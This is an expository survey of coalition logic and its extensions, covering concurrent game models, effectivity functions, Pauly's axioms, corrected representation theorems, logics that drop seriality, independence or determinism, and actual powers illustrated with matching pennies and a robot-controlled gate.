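# Logics of coalitional ability extended with knowledge, time, costs and chance: results and open problems

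## What it means for a coalition to be able to force an outcome

Coalition logic is a modal logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can bring about by acting together. It goes back to Marc Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999), and its fullest early treatment is Pauly's doctoral thesis, *Logic for Social Software* (2001). "Social software" here means procedures, such as voting rules and methods for dividing a cake, in which several agents interact under fixed rules. Pauly wanted to prove such procedures correct the way computer scientists prove programs correct.

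The central formula of the logic is ⟨C⟩φ. It means that coalition C has a joint action that makes φ true at the next state, whatever the other agents do. A coalition here is any set of agents, with no requirement that its members share a goal. The empty set counts as a coalition, and so does the set of all agents, the grand coalition. (Pauly's later texts have [C]φ for the same thing.)

### States, propositions and modal operators

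A proposition is a statement that is true or false in a given situation, such as "the coins match". Logicians call these situations states, or possible worlds. Letters such as p and q stand for the simplest propositions, and the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") build longer formulas from them. ⊤ stands for a formula that is always true, and ⊥ for one that is always false.

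A modal operator makes the truth of a formula at one state depend on what holds at other states. The two basic operators are □ and ◇. In the standard definition (Jamroga 2015, *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*), □φ is true at a state if φ holds at every state accessible from it, and ◇φ is true if φ holds at at least one of them. Which states are accessible depends on the application. *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Penczek) gives the example of two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides. The carriage has three positions, and it can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay put. If the accessible states are those that can come next, then at position 0, ◇(the carriage is at position 1) is true and □(the carriage is at position 1) is false.

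This leaves open which robot, if either, can ensure that the carriage reaches position 1. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, points out a problem with answering this by giving each robot its own accessibility relation. If agent 1 can act to bring about one state and agent 2 can act to bring about another, the model does not determine what happens when both act at once. Pauly's solution was to make the next state depend on the combination of all agents' actions.

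### Concurrent game models

The models that result have five ingredients, here in a form close to that of Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*:

- a finite, nonempty set N of agents;
- a nonempty set S of states;
- for each agent and each state, a nonempty set of available actions;
- an outcome function o, which assigns a next state to each state together with one available action for every agent;
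- a labelling, which fixes the simple propositions that are true at each state.

All agents choose their actions at the same time, so each state defines a one-round game whose outcomes are states with their own games. The definition also covers games in which players take turns. At each state of such a game, all agents but one have a single action, "pass".

A joint action of C, written σ_C, consists of one available action for each member of C. The truth condition for the central formula is then:

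⟨C⟩φ is true at state s if and only if **there is** a joint action σ_C such that, **for every** joint action σ_{N∖C} of the remaining agents, φ is true at the state o(s, σ_C, σ_{N∖C}).

In coalition logic, C can force φ if it has an action that guarantees φ whatever the others choose. Social choice theorists call this α-effectivity. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives a weaker notion, β-effectivity, which requires only that C have a suitable response to each choice the others might make.

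For the empty coalition and the grand coalition, the operator reduces to the familiar □ and ◇ respectively. The empty coalition has only one joint action, in which nobody does anything, so ⟨∅⟩φ means that φ is true at every possible next state. The grand coalition has no opponents, so ⟨N⟩φ means that φ is true at some possible next state. With a single agent, these are the only two coalitions, so coalition logic is ordinary modal logic.

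These models rest on three assumptions, which Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, call seriality (every coalition always has an available joint action), independence (two disjoint coalitions can always combine their available joint actions) and determinism (a joint action by all agents has exactly one outcome). They argue that all three are too strong. Independence, for example, fails when two people can each take the last free chair but cannot both take it. Standard coalition logic keeps the assumptions, and several of its axioms depend on them. Li and Ju also stress that "available" describes what an agent can in fact do, whether or not the agent knows it.

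### Matching pennies

In matching pennies each of two players lays down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins if the faces match and player 2 wins if they differ. Coalition logic ignores who wants what, so only the possible results matter. From the starting state there are four possible next states:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | hh (match) | ht (mismatch) |
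| **Player 1: tails** | th (mismatch) | tt (match) |

The definition requires an action at every state, so at each of the four results both players have only the action "wait", which changes nothing. Let p be the proposition "the coins match", which is true only at hh and tt.

Player 1 cannot force a match at the starting state. If player 1 lays heads, the next state is hh or ht, depending on player 2, and p is false at ht. If player 1 lays tails, the next state is th or tt, and p is false at th. Therefore ⟨1⟩p is false. Player 1 cannot force a mismatch either, because p is true at hh and at tt, so ⟨1⟩¬p is also false. The table is symmetric, so ⟨2⟩p and ⟨2⟩¬p are false too.

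Together the players can force either outcome. If both lay heads, the coins match, and if one lays heads and the other tails, they do not, so ⟨{1,2}⟩p and ⟨{1,2}⟩¬p are both true. The definition requires only that a suitable joint action exist, and the model does not describe how the players would agree on it.

A single player here can force neither p nor its negation, which Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, calls "full inability" with respect to p. Wang distinguishes this from the case of a coalition that cannot force φ but can force ¬φ. A voter with a veto cannot pass a bill alone but can block it, whereas a marginal voter can do neither. The formula ¬⟨C⟩φ is true of both voters. Full inability is also relative to a proposition. Player 1 cannot control whether the coins match but can decide whether the first coin shows heads.

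### Effectivity functions

An effectivity function collects all such facts about a state in one object. For each coalition C it gives a family E(C) of sets of states, and a set X belongs to E(C) if C has a joint action that guarantees a next state in X. Moulin and Peleg introduced these functions in 1982 to study voting in committees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017). For the starting state of matching pennies, and counting only sets of the four results, the function is:

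| Coalition C | Sets in E(C) | How many |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {hh, ht, th, tt} | 1 |
| {1} | {hh, ht}, {th, tt} and every set that includes one of them | 7 |
| {2} | {hh, th}, {ht, tt} and every set that includes one of them | 7 |
| {1, 2} | every nonempty set | 15 |

If X belongs to E(C) at s, so does every set that includes X, because an action that guarantees a result in X also guarantees a result in the larger set. We can now state the truth condition more briefly: ⟨C⟩φ is true at s exactly when the set of states where φ is true belongs to E(C) at s. The states where p is true form the set {hh, tt}, which appears in the row for {1, 2} but not in the rows for {1} and {2}. This agrees with the calculation above.

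The function depends on how finely the model describes the results. If the model has only two next states, "match" and "mismatch", each player alone can force only the set of both, just like the empty coalition, and the model no longer shows that the players control their own coins. Either model can be appropriate, depending on the question. Not every function of this type comes from a game, and a representation theorem gives the conditions under which one does.

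### The axioms

An axiom system is a stock of formulas and rules from which to derive others. For coalition logic it contains the laws of ordinary propositional logic and four axioms about power, in the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬⟨C⟩⊥ | No coalition can force a contradiction. |
| ⟨C⟩⊤ | Every coalition can force something, if only a trivial truth. |
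| ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ | If φ is possible at the next state, all agents together can make it true. |
| (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C∪D⟩(φ∧ψ), for C and D with no common member | Separate coalitions can combine what they can force. |

There is also a monotonicity rule, which lets us infer ⟨C⟩φ → ⟨C⟩ψ from a proof of φ → ψ. This means a coalition that can force an outcome can also force whatever logically follows from it.

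The third axiom depends on determinism. If φ is true at some possible next state, then at least one combination of actions by all the agents leads to that state and no other, so the grand coalition can force φ by choosing those actions. If a coin toss decided between two next states after everybody had acted, φ could be possible without any coalition being able to force it.

The fourth axiom, superadditivity, makes this a logic of coalitions. If two coalitions have no members in common and each can force an outcome, then together they can force both outcomes. In an example from Li and Ju, Adam and Bob are shut in a laboratory where gas will soon leak, and there are two masks. Each can ensure his own survival by putting on a mask, so together they can ensure that both survive. The axiom can fail if the coalitions share members. In matching pennies, player 1 can force the first coin to show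 heads and can also force it to show tails, but cannot do both in one move.

It follows from the axioms that a coalition loses no power when it gains members. Suppose C can force φ, and let D be a larger coalition that includes C. The newcomers can force ⊤ by the second axiom, so by superadditivity D can force φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ. Pauly considers an apparent counterexample in which a robot football team can no longer win after it gains a malfunctioning robot that always blocks the opponents' goal. In a concurrent game model, though, that robot was already an agent before it joined. If blocking was among its actions then, the original team could not force a win either.

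Second, if C can force φ, the remaining agents cannot force ¬φ. Otherwise, by superadditivity, the grand coalition could force φ ∧ ¬φ, which the first axiom excludes.

### When neither side can force the result

The converse of that last principle fails, since the other players may be unable to force ¬φ even when C cannot force φ. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 cannot force a match, and player 2 cannot force a mismatch.

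The mistake is in the order of the quantifiers. If C cannot force φ, then for every joint action of C the others have *some* reply that makes φ false, but there may be no single reply that works against all of C's actions. Player 2 can avoid a match by playing tails against heads and heads against tails, but has to choose without seeing player 1's coin, so neither choice guarantees a mismatch.

In some games the backward reading is correct. It holds wherever a single agent decides the next state, since that agent belongs either to C or to the rest. It can also hold when everybody acts at once. Under the Treaty of Rome, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes.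 A coalition can force adoption if it holds at least 12 votes, and it can force rejection if it holds at least 6, because the others then have 11 at most. Any coalition with fewer than 12 votes leaves at least 6 to the rest. So whoever cannot force adoption faces opponents who can force rejection. (On proposals from the Commission, Luxembourg never made a difference. The other countries' votes are all even numbers, and one vote cannot lift an even total past either threshold. Other acts needed 12 votes from at least four member states, and there Luxembourg could be the decisive fourth beside France, Germany and Italy.)

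The converse, ¬⟨N∖C⟩¬φ → ⟨C⟩φ, is not part of coalition logic itself. Pauly added it as an axiom and gave a complete system for games where it holds.

### Proofs, algorithms and their cost

An axiom system is *sound* if every formula it proves is true at every state of every model in the intended class. It is *complete* if it proves every formula that is true at all those states. Pauly proves that the system above has both properties.

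*Model checking* is the task of deciding whether a given formula is true in a given model. For coalition logic, a simple algorithm works through the parts of the formula from shortest to longest, marking the states where each is true. For ⟨C⟩ψ, it marks a state if C can force some set there that lies inside the states marked for ψ. Pauly shows that this takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. He measures the model's size by counting the smallest sets each coalition can force at each state, so a model with few states can still be large. With ten states, one coalition can have as many as 252 of these sets at a single state.

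*Satisfiability* is the task of deciding whether a formula is true at some state of some model. The answer can depend on which agents the models include. For example, ¬⟨1⟩p ∧ ¬⟨1⟩q ∧ ⟨1⟩(p∨q) means that agent 1 can force neither p nor q but can force p∨q. If agent 1 is the only agent, no model satisfies this formula, because agent 1 chooses the next state alone, and choosing one where p∨q is true forces p or forces q. The formula is satisfiable if there is a second agent who decides which of p and q holds.

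*Expressivity* concerns which properties can be expressed in a language and which models its formulas can distinguish. Pauly compares two small games. In one, the next state is t if both players choose "right" and s otherwise. In the other, it is always s. Each player alone has the same powers in both games, so formulas that mention only single agents cannot distinguish them. The formula ⟨{1,2}⟩p, with p true only at t, distinguishes them because the two players together can force t only in the first game.

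Complexity classes measure how the cost of such tasks grows with the length n of the input:

| Class | What an algorithm needs |
|---|---|
| P | Time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |
| PSPACE | Memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n; the time may be exponential |
| EXPTIME | Time up to 2 raised to a fixed power of n |
| 2EXPTIME | Time up to 2 raised to an EXPTIME bound |
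| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every case correctly |

Each of the four classes includes those above it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

Pauly proved that satisfiability for coalition logic is PSPACE-complete. It is PSPACE-hard because the formulas with ⟨∅⟩ and ⟨N⟩ form ordinary modal logic, whose satisfiability problem is already PSPACE-complete. For the upper bound, Pauly recasts the problem as a game between two players. One proposes truth values for all parts of the formula, and the other challenges a combination of them, such as the claim that several separate coalitions have certain powers while their union lacks the combined power. Each challenge removes one layer of operators, so the game is short and searching it takes little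 memory.

The problem is this hard because formulas can mention groups of several agents. If they may mention only single agents, satisfiability with two or more agents is only NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that are quick to check, and it lies within PSPACE.

The operator ⟨C⟩ describes what a coalition C can force in one move. Alternating-time temporal logic extends it to strategies over many moves, and other extensions add knowledge, costs or probabilities. For each of these logics, we can ask whether it has a complete axiom system, whether an algorithm can decide it and in which complexity class, and which patterns of power its formulas describe.

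## Which patterns of power can come from a game

An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, the sets of next states that the coalition can force. Not every such list comes from a game. Suppose that E({1}) contains {a} and E({2}) contains {b}, where a and b are different states. Then player 1 can force a and player 2 can force b, which is impossible in a concurrent game. A representation theorem gives conditions that an effectivity function meets exactly when some game produces it.

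With such a theorem, logicians can work with powers alone and leave out the actions behind them. Pauly used one to prove that the axioms of coalition logic are complete. It concerns the sets in E(C), which logicians call the alpha powers of C. (Actual powers, the exact sets of outcomes that joint actions leave open, obey different conditions.)

### Five conditions that every game meets

Pauly calls an effectivity function *playable* if it meets five conditions. Each follows from the definition of a concurrent game. Let S be the set of states.

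- *Liveness*: the empty set is never in E(C). Whatever C does, the others act too and some next state results, so no action can confine the result to the empty set.
- *Safety*: S is always in E(C). Every agent has an available action, so C has a joint action, and whatever comes next lies in S.
- *Outcome monotonicity*: if X is in E(C) and Y includes X, then Y is in E(C). The action that guarantees a result in X also guarantees one in Y.
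- *Superadditivity*: if C and D have no common member, X is in E(C) and Y is in E(D), then X∩Y is in E(C∪D). Take a joint action of C that guarantees X and one of D that guarantees Y. No agent has to do two things at once, so C∪D can carry out both, and the result lies in X and in Y.
- *Maximality of the grand coalition*: if the complement of X is not in E(∅), then X is in E(N). The empty coalition can force exactly those sets that include every reachable next state. If the complement of X is not one of them, some reachable state lies in X, and all the agents together can act so as to reach it.

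Outcome monotonicity corresponds to the monotonicity rule of coalition logic, and the other conditions correspond to its four axioms. Safety depends on seriality, superadditivity on independence, and maximality on determinism.

### Building a game from the conditions

The harder half of the theorem shows that for any function E that meets the conditions, there is a game with exactly the powers E describes. Suppose first that S is finite. The empty coalition is disjoint from itself, so by superadditivity the intersection of any two sets in E(∅) is also in E(∅). Since E(∅) contains only finitely many sets, the intersection of all of them, T, is also in E(∅). T is therefore the smallest set in E(∅), and it will be the set of reachable next states in the game.

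One game that does the job works as follows, with n players who all move at once:

1. Each player names a coalition to which he or she belongs, and a set that this coalition can force according to E.
2. A coalition forms if all its members name it together with the same set.
3. The next state must lie in T and in the set of every coalition that has formed.
4. Each player also names a number from 1 to n and a rule that picks one state from any nonempty set. The sum of the numbers, modulo n, selects a player, and that player's rule picks the next state from those still allowed.

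There is always a state to pick. Each player names only one coalition, so no two of the coalitions that form share a member. By superadditivity, their union can force the intersection of T and all their sets, and by liveness this intersection is nonempty.

If X is in E(C), the members of C can force X by all naming C and X. The game must also give no coalition more power than E does. Suppose that C leaves out at least one player and can force Y. Let each player outside C name the coalition containing only that player, and the set S. Then only coalitions inside C restrict the result, and they restrict it to some set Z in E(C). An outsider can choose a number that makes them the selected player, and can then pick any state in Z. So Y must include all of Z, and by outcome monotonicity Y is in E(C). If C is the grand coalition, its action leads to a single state t in T. The complement of {t}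 does not include all of T, so it is not in E(∅), and by maximality {t} is in E(N).

In matching pennies with only two results, "match" and "mismatch", each player alone can force only the set containing both, and together they can force either one. In the new game, if both players name the coalition {1, 2} and the set {match}, the result is "match". If player 1 names them but player 2 names something else, the coalition does not form and both results remain allowed. Player 2 can then pick "mismatch" if selected by the numbers. The players have many more than two actions in the new game, but every coalition has the same powers as in the original.

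### A pattern that no game produces

Pauly stated the theorem without restricting it to finitely many states. Valentin Goranko, Wojciech Jamroga and Paolo Turrini (2013) showed in *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions* that the unrestricted theorem is false.

A counterexample needs only one agent. Let the states be the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent can force exactly the infinite sets, and the empty coalition can force exactly the cofinite sets, which are those that leave out only finitely many numbers. All five conditions hold:

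| Condition | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Liveness | The empty set is neither infinite nor cofinite. |
| Safety | The set of all numbers is both. |
| Outcome monotonicity | Adding numbers to an infinite set leaves it infinite, and adding them to a cofinite set leaves it cofinite. |
| Superadditivity | Two cofinite sets overlap in a cofinite set, and a cofinite set overlaps an infinite one in an infinite set. |
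| Maximality | If the complement of X is not cofinite, X is infinite, so the agent can force it. |

Yet no game has these powers. In a game with one agent, each action leads to a single number t, so the agent can force the finite set {t}. In the counterexample, the agent can force an even number, a multiple of 4, a multiple of 8 and so on, but cannot force any particular number. The construction above fails when it forms T, because each number is missing from some cofinite set, so the intersection of all cofinite sets is empty.

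Goranko and colleagues call a function *truly playable* if it meets one further condition. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) call it the crown condition in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*, and formulate it as the requirement that every set X in E(N) contain a state x such that {x} is also in E(N). The condition makes explicit that one state results when all agents have acted.

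Given the other five conditions, the crown condition holds exactly when E(∅) has a smallest member. To prove that the crown condition implies this, let T be the set of all states x such that {x} is in E(N). If T were not in E(∅), maximality would put the complement of T in E(N). By the crown condition, the complement would then contain some x with {x} in E(N), but all such states are in T. So T is in E(∅). It is also the smallest member, because if Y is in E(∅) and x is in T, then by superadditivity the grand coalition can force the overlap of {x} and Y. This overlap must be nonempty, so x is in Y. With T available, the game from the previous section also works for infinitely many states. The corrected theorem is that the truly playable functions are exactly those that come from concurrent games. When there are finitely many states, every playable function is truly playable.

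### Why the axioms survived

The error in the theorem did not undermine Pauly's axiom system, although his completeness proof relied on the theorem. Li and Ju (2024), in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*, credit Goranko and colleagues with showing that the playable and the truly playable functions give the same set of valid formulas.

Any formula that is satisfiable in a playable model is also satisfiable in a concurrent game model. This holds even when the playable model's effectivity functions come from no game, because a single formula can make only finitely many distinctions. If the formula has k subformulas, counting itself, grouping the states by which subformulas are true at them gives at most 2^k groups. These groups become the states of a new model. The powers at each group are defined using one state s chosen from it. A coalition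 can force a collection of groups if, at s, it could force the set of all states in those groups. All five playability conditions carry over, and each subformula keeps its truth value because the states where it is true always make up complete groups. The new model is finite, so it comes from a game.

In the example with the natural numbers, let p be true at the even numbers, and suppose the formula uses only p and ⟨1⟩p. If every number has the same effectivity function, the groups are the even numbers and the odd numbers. Both are infinite, so the agent can force either, as in a game with one action for each. The formula's truth does not depend on whether the agent can force a particular number.

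### Finished games, a single chair and a tilting table

The corrected theorem still assumes seriality, independence and determinism. Li and Ju drop all three. In their general concurrent game models, a combination of actions by all agents leads to a *set* of possible next states, which may be empty or have several members. A joint action of C is available if, combined with some actions of the other agents, it leads to at least one next state. ⟨C⟩φ is true if C has an available joint action that can lead only to states where φ is true.

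Li and Ju argue against each assumption with everyday cases. Seriality fails when a game is over. Once somebody has won at rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players have no moves left. Li and Ju concede that giving the players a single "do nothing" action, which changes nothing, seems to cause no trouble. Their case against seriality is therefore mostly that a model without it describes the situation more directly.

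The case against independence is stronger. In the example of the last free chair, either person can sit down, but not both. A defender of independence might describe the actions as *trying* to sit, since two people can always try at once. Li and Ju reply that this would make every joint action available, even though it makes sense to say that the two cannot sit at the same time. The result of both trying would also be uncertain, so this defence of independence would give a reason to doubt determinism.

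Their example against determinism comes from Marek Sergot. An agent can tilt a table that has a vase on it. The vase may or may not slide off, and if it falls, it may or may not break. We could restore determinism by adding nature as a further player whose choice determines the outcome. Li and Ju accept this for some cases, such as rain, but find it strange for a vase that breaks after being thrown out of a window, because it is unclear what nature contributed. A finer description of the actions can also restore determinism, for example by distinguishing different ways of pushing through a doorway. So whether the assumptions hold depends partly on how the modeller describes the actions.

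All three can fail in a single model. Adam and Bob are again shut in the gas laboratory, but this time there is only one mask, and the container may or may not leak:

| | Bob does nothing | Bob puts on the mask |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam does nothing** | both survive or both die | Bob survives, Adam may die |
| **Adam puts on the mask** | Adam survives, Bob may die | impossible |

Adam can force his own survival and Bob can force his, but together they cannot force both to survive, so superadditivity fails. Maximality also fails, because it is possible for both to survive even though the grand coalition cannot force it. Li and Ju also stipulate that neither man can act once one of them has died, and at those states even ⟨C⟩⊤ is false.

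Without independence, ⟨C⟩φ is a weaker claim than in standard coalition logic, because "whatever the others do" covers only what the others can do at the same time as C's action. In the chair example, let p mean that the first person is sitting. The first person can force p by sitting down, and the second can force ¬p by sitting down, because each can sit only if the other stays standing. In standard coalition logic, two disjoint coalitions can never have such opposed powers.

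### Eight logics

Each assumption can be kept or dropped separately, which gives eight classes of models. The classes overlap, because a class "without independence" allows independence but does not require it. Standard concurrent game models, for example, belong to all eight.

To see which axioms each class loses, Li and Ju rewrite the axiom system of coalition logic so that each assumption has an axiom of its own. Four principles remain valid in every class, besides the laws of propositional logic:

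- ¬⟨C⟩⊥;
- ⟨∅⟩(φ→ψ) → (⟨C⟩φ→⟨C⟩ψ);
- ⟨C⟩φ → ⟨D⟩φ, if D includes C;
- a rule that allows us to infer ⟨C⟩ψ → ⟨∅⟩φ from a proof of φ.

Together these principles form what Li and Ju call minimal coalition logic. In standard coalition logic, the third principle follows from superadditivity and ⟨C⟩⊤. The minimal logic has neither, so it needs the third principle as an axiom.

The other three axioms go with the three assumptions. ⟨C⟩⊤ goes with seriality and superadditivity with independence. The axiom for determinism is new:

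⟨C⟩(φ∨ψ) → (⟨C⟩φ ∨ ⟨N⟩ψ).

Suppose C has an action that guarantees φ∨ψ. If this action does not guarantee φ, it can lead to some state where φ is false and ψ is true. In a deterministic game, some combination of all players' actions leads to that state alone, so the grand coalition can force ψ.

This replaces the maximality axiom, ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ, which logicians usually associate with determinism. Li and Ju point out that maximality can fail in a deterministic game that is not serial. At a state where nobody can act, no coalition, including the empty one, can force anything, so ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ is true and ⟨N⟩φ is false. Maximality is valid if the game is both serial and deterministic.

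Each logic in this family consists of the minimal system plus the axioms for the assumptions it keeps. Pauly had proved completeness for the logic with all three assumptions, and Li and Ju for the one with none. In their second paper, Li and Ju prove it for all eight with a single method, without using a representation theorem. They rewrite each formula in a standard form and reduce the question of its validity to questions about formulas with fewer layers of operators. The main step is to determine which ability claims in a formula can take effect together. If the logic assumes independence, claims about coalitions with no common members can take effect together. Otherwise, the claims of at most one nonempty coalition can take effect at a time, alongside those of the empty coalition.

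A game can satisfy an axiom without meeting the assumption behind it. ⟨C⟩⊤ is valid in a game exactly when C can act at every state, but Li and Ju note that the other two axioms do not correspond so closely to their assumptions. Suppose a single agent has three actions, one leading to state t, one to state u, and one to either t or u by chance. The third action makes the game nondeterministic, but the determinism axiom is still valid because the agent can also use one of the first two actions to force anything it can force with the third. Similarly, superadditivity holds if every available combination of actions leads to the same state, even if some combinations are unavailable.

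### Representation without the three assumptions

The corresponding question for effectivity functions is which of them come from a game in each of the eight classes. Chen and colleagues prove that the following conditions are necessary, for any finite number of agents. For all classes, E must satisfy liveness and outcome monotonicity, and larger coalitions must have all the powers of smaller ones. E(∅) must either be empty or have a smallest member T, the set of reachable states. Finally, powers must be *grounded*: if C can force X, it can also force some subset of X that contains only reachable states. (If E(∅) is empty, no state is reachable, and by liveness no coalition has any powers.)

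Seriality adds the condition that every coalition has at least one power, independence adds superadditivity, and determinism adds the condition that the grand coalition can force {t} for every reachable t. With all three added, the conditions are equivalent to true playability.

Before 2026, whether the conditions are also sufficient had been settled only for standard games and, in a manuscript by Chenwei Shi and Wei Wang (2024), for games that are serial and deterministic but need not be independent. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues proved sufficiency for all eight classes with two agents. Their construction gives each player actions labelled with the sets to be forced, then pairs the actions so that each has exactly the right outcomes. For the two-result version of matching pennies, it gives each player six actions instead of the original two.

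In July 2026, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes extended their result to any finite number of agents for the four classes that do not require independence, in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*.

A simple game shows why these four classes are manageable. Every player either passes or signs up for a plan, which consists of a nonempty coalition C and a set B of reachable states that C can force according to E. Only members of C may sign up for the plan, and all players who sign up must choose the same plan. Combinations of actions that break these rules are unavailable. If all of C sign up, the result lies in B. Otherwise any state in T may result. A coalition can therefore force exactly what its own plans, or those of smaller coalitions inside it, guarantee. If the game has to be deterministic, the players can pick a single state with numbers and rules,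 as before. There is no need to reconcile the plans of separate coalitions, because they can never take effect together. If there are finitely many states, the game needs only finitely many actions, whereas the construction of Chen and colleagues, which also covers actual powers, may need infinitely many.

The table sets out the position for three or more agents:

| Assumptions kept | Axioms lost | Proof that the conditions suffice |
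|---|---|---|
| all three | none | Pauly, as corrected in 2013 |
| seriality, determinism | superadditivity | Shi and Wang; Chen and colleagues, July 2026 |
| seriality | superadditivity, determinism | Chen and colleagues, July 2026 |
| determinism | ⟨C⟩⊤, superadditivity | Chen and colleagues, July 2026 |
| none | all three | Chen and colleagues, July 2026 |
| seriality, independence | determinism | in neither 2026 paper |
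| independence, determinism | ⟨C⟩⊤ | in neither 2026 paper |
| independence | ⟨C⟩⊤, determinism | in neither 2026 paper |

The two papers don't cover the last three cases, but the game in which players name coalitions and sets settles them. If the game must be serial and independent but need not be deterministic, the numbers and the picking rules can be dropped, and every state that is still allowed is a possible result. The earlier argument then works for every coalition, including the grand coalition. If seriality is not required, each state can be treated separately. Where no coalition has any powers, nobody has an action. Everywhere else all coalitions have powers, so the naming game applies, with the picking rules only if determinism is required. The conditions are therefore sufficient for alpha powers in all eight classes. Chen and colleagues reach alpha powers through actual powers,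 for which independence among three or more agents is a much harder problem.

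## What a coalition's action leaves open to others

A coalition that can force a set of results can also force every set containing it, so its alpha powers include many sets that match no particular action. An *actual power* is the exact set of next states that remain possible after the coalition fixes one joint action and before the other agents choose. Each available joint action gives one actual power, and different actions may give the same one. Adding every set that contains an actual power gives the alpha powers, but the alpha powers do not determine the actual powers.

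### Two robots and a gate

In an example from Chen and colleagues, two robots, a and b, send commands to a warehouse gate at the same time. Robot a has the higher authority and can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to b. Robot b can send "open" or "close". Delegation works in one version of the example, but in the other it is broken, and the gate closes whenever a delegates.

| | b: open | b: close |
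|---|---|---|
| **a: open** | open | open |
| **a: close** | closed | closed |
| **a: delegate (working)** | open | closed |
| **a: delegate (broken)** | closed | closed |

Let W be the set {closed, open}. Both versions give every coalition the same alpha powers:

| Coalition | Alpha powers, working | Alpha powers, broken |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | W | W |
| {a} | {closed}, {open}, W | {closed}, {open}, W |
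| {b} | W | W |
| {a, b} | {closed}, {open}, W | {closed}, {open}, W |

The actual powers of robot a differ:

| Coalition | Actual powers, working | Actual powers, broken |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | W | W |
| {a} | {closed}, {open}, W | {closed}, {open} |
| {b} | W | W |
| {a, b} | {closed}, {open} | {closed}, {open} |

When delegation works, a can leave both results open by delegating, so W is an actual power of a. When delegation is broken, every command from a settles the result, so W is not an actual power. It is still an alpha power, but only because it includes {closed} and {open}.

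Coalition logic cannot distinguish the two gates. The formula ⟨C⟩φ is true exactly when at least one of C's actual powers is contained in the set of states where φ is true, and adding supersets of these powers never changes whether this condition holds.

### Guaranteeing one thing and permitting others

*Socially friendly and group protecting coalition logics* (2018), by Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist, introduces a logic that can express the difference. The formula [C](φ; ψ1, …, ψk) means that C has a joint action that guarantees φ and leaves the other agents able to achieve each of ψ1, …, ψk by responding suitably. The others may need a different response for each ψ, so they may not be able to achieve all of them at once.

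Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, restate the truth condition in terms of actual powers:

[C](φ; ψ1, …, ψk) is true at state s if and only if C has an actual power X at s such that φ is true at every state in X and each ψi is true at some state in X.

With no ψ at all, this is just ⟨C⟩φ.

Let p mean that the gate is open. The formula [a](⊤; p, ¬p) means that a can let b choose whether the gate is open. The formula is true in the version where delegation works and false in the version where it is broken. Since both versions have the same alpha powers, a truth condition that uses only alpha powers cannot distinguish them. For example, if X could be any alpha power in the condition above, W would qualify in both versions, and the formula would wrongly be true where delegation is broken.

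A single action must leave all the alternatives open. At the broken gate, [a](⊤; p) and [a](⊤; ¬p) are both true, because a can either open or close the gate. Their conjunction is therefore weaker than [a](⊤; p, ¬p).

In standard concurrent game models, every state in X results from some response by the other agents, so they can bring it about. If the game is not deterministic, whether a state in X is reached may also depend on chance. The condition on actual powers then guarantees only that some response *may* lead to ψ.

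Goranko gave a complete axiom system for the two-agent case in *Complete axiomatization and decidability of the logic of two-agent cooperative strategic interaction* (2026). Chen and colleagues report that completeness for more agents is still open. One possible approach is to use models that list actual powers instead of actions, much as Pauly did with alpha powers. This requires knowing which lists of actual powers come from games.

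### Single players in two-player games

Johan van Benthem, Nick Bezhanishvili and Sebastian Enqvist had already answered part of this question in *A new game equivalence, its logic and algebra* (2019). They studied games in which two players take turns and may not see everything that has happened. A strategy must prescribe the same action in situations the player cannot tell apart. They define a player's basic powers as the exact sets of final results that such strategies leave open.

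They proved that two lists of sets are the basic powers of the two players in some game exactly when three conditions hold:

- Each player has at least one power.
- Every power of one player overlaps every power of the other.
- Both players' powers cover the same states overall.

Chen and colleagues explain that the proof needs only two-move games, in which a acts and then b acts without having seen a's choice. This is equivalent to both moving at the same time, so the theorem also holds for concurrent games.

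We can also check directly that the conditions suffice by defining a game in which each player names one of their powers, a favourite state, and either 0 or 1. If the two numbers are equal, the result is a's favourite state, and otherwise it is b's. If that state is not in both named powers, a fixed rule picks one that is. Suppose a names X, so that the result is always in X, and let x be any state in X. By the third condition, b has a power that contains x. If b names that power, with x as favourite and a different number from a's, the result is x. So a's action leaves open exactly the states in X. The same argument works for b's actions, with equal numbers instead of different ones.

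The theorem covers only single players in games that are serial, independent and deterministic. With two agents, the actual powers of the remaining coalitions follow from it. The empty coalition has one actual power, the set of all reachable states, and the grand coalition's actual powers are the sets {t} for each reachable state t.

### Four conditions for two agents

The other seven classes of games need conditions that mention all coalitions. In March 2026 Chen and colleagues proved that, with two agents, a list of actual powers comes from a general concurrent game exactly when it meets four conditions:

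- *Triviality*: the empty coalition has at most one actual power, because it has only one joint action.
- *Liveness*: the empty set is not an actual power of any coalition.
- *Inclusion*: if D includes C, every actual power of D lies inside some actual power of C. When the additional members take back their part of D's action, the results that were possible remain possible.
- *Decomposition*: if D includes C, every actual power of C is a union of actual powers of D. Each way for the additional members to act leaves open some part of what C left open, and these parts together make up the whole.

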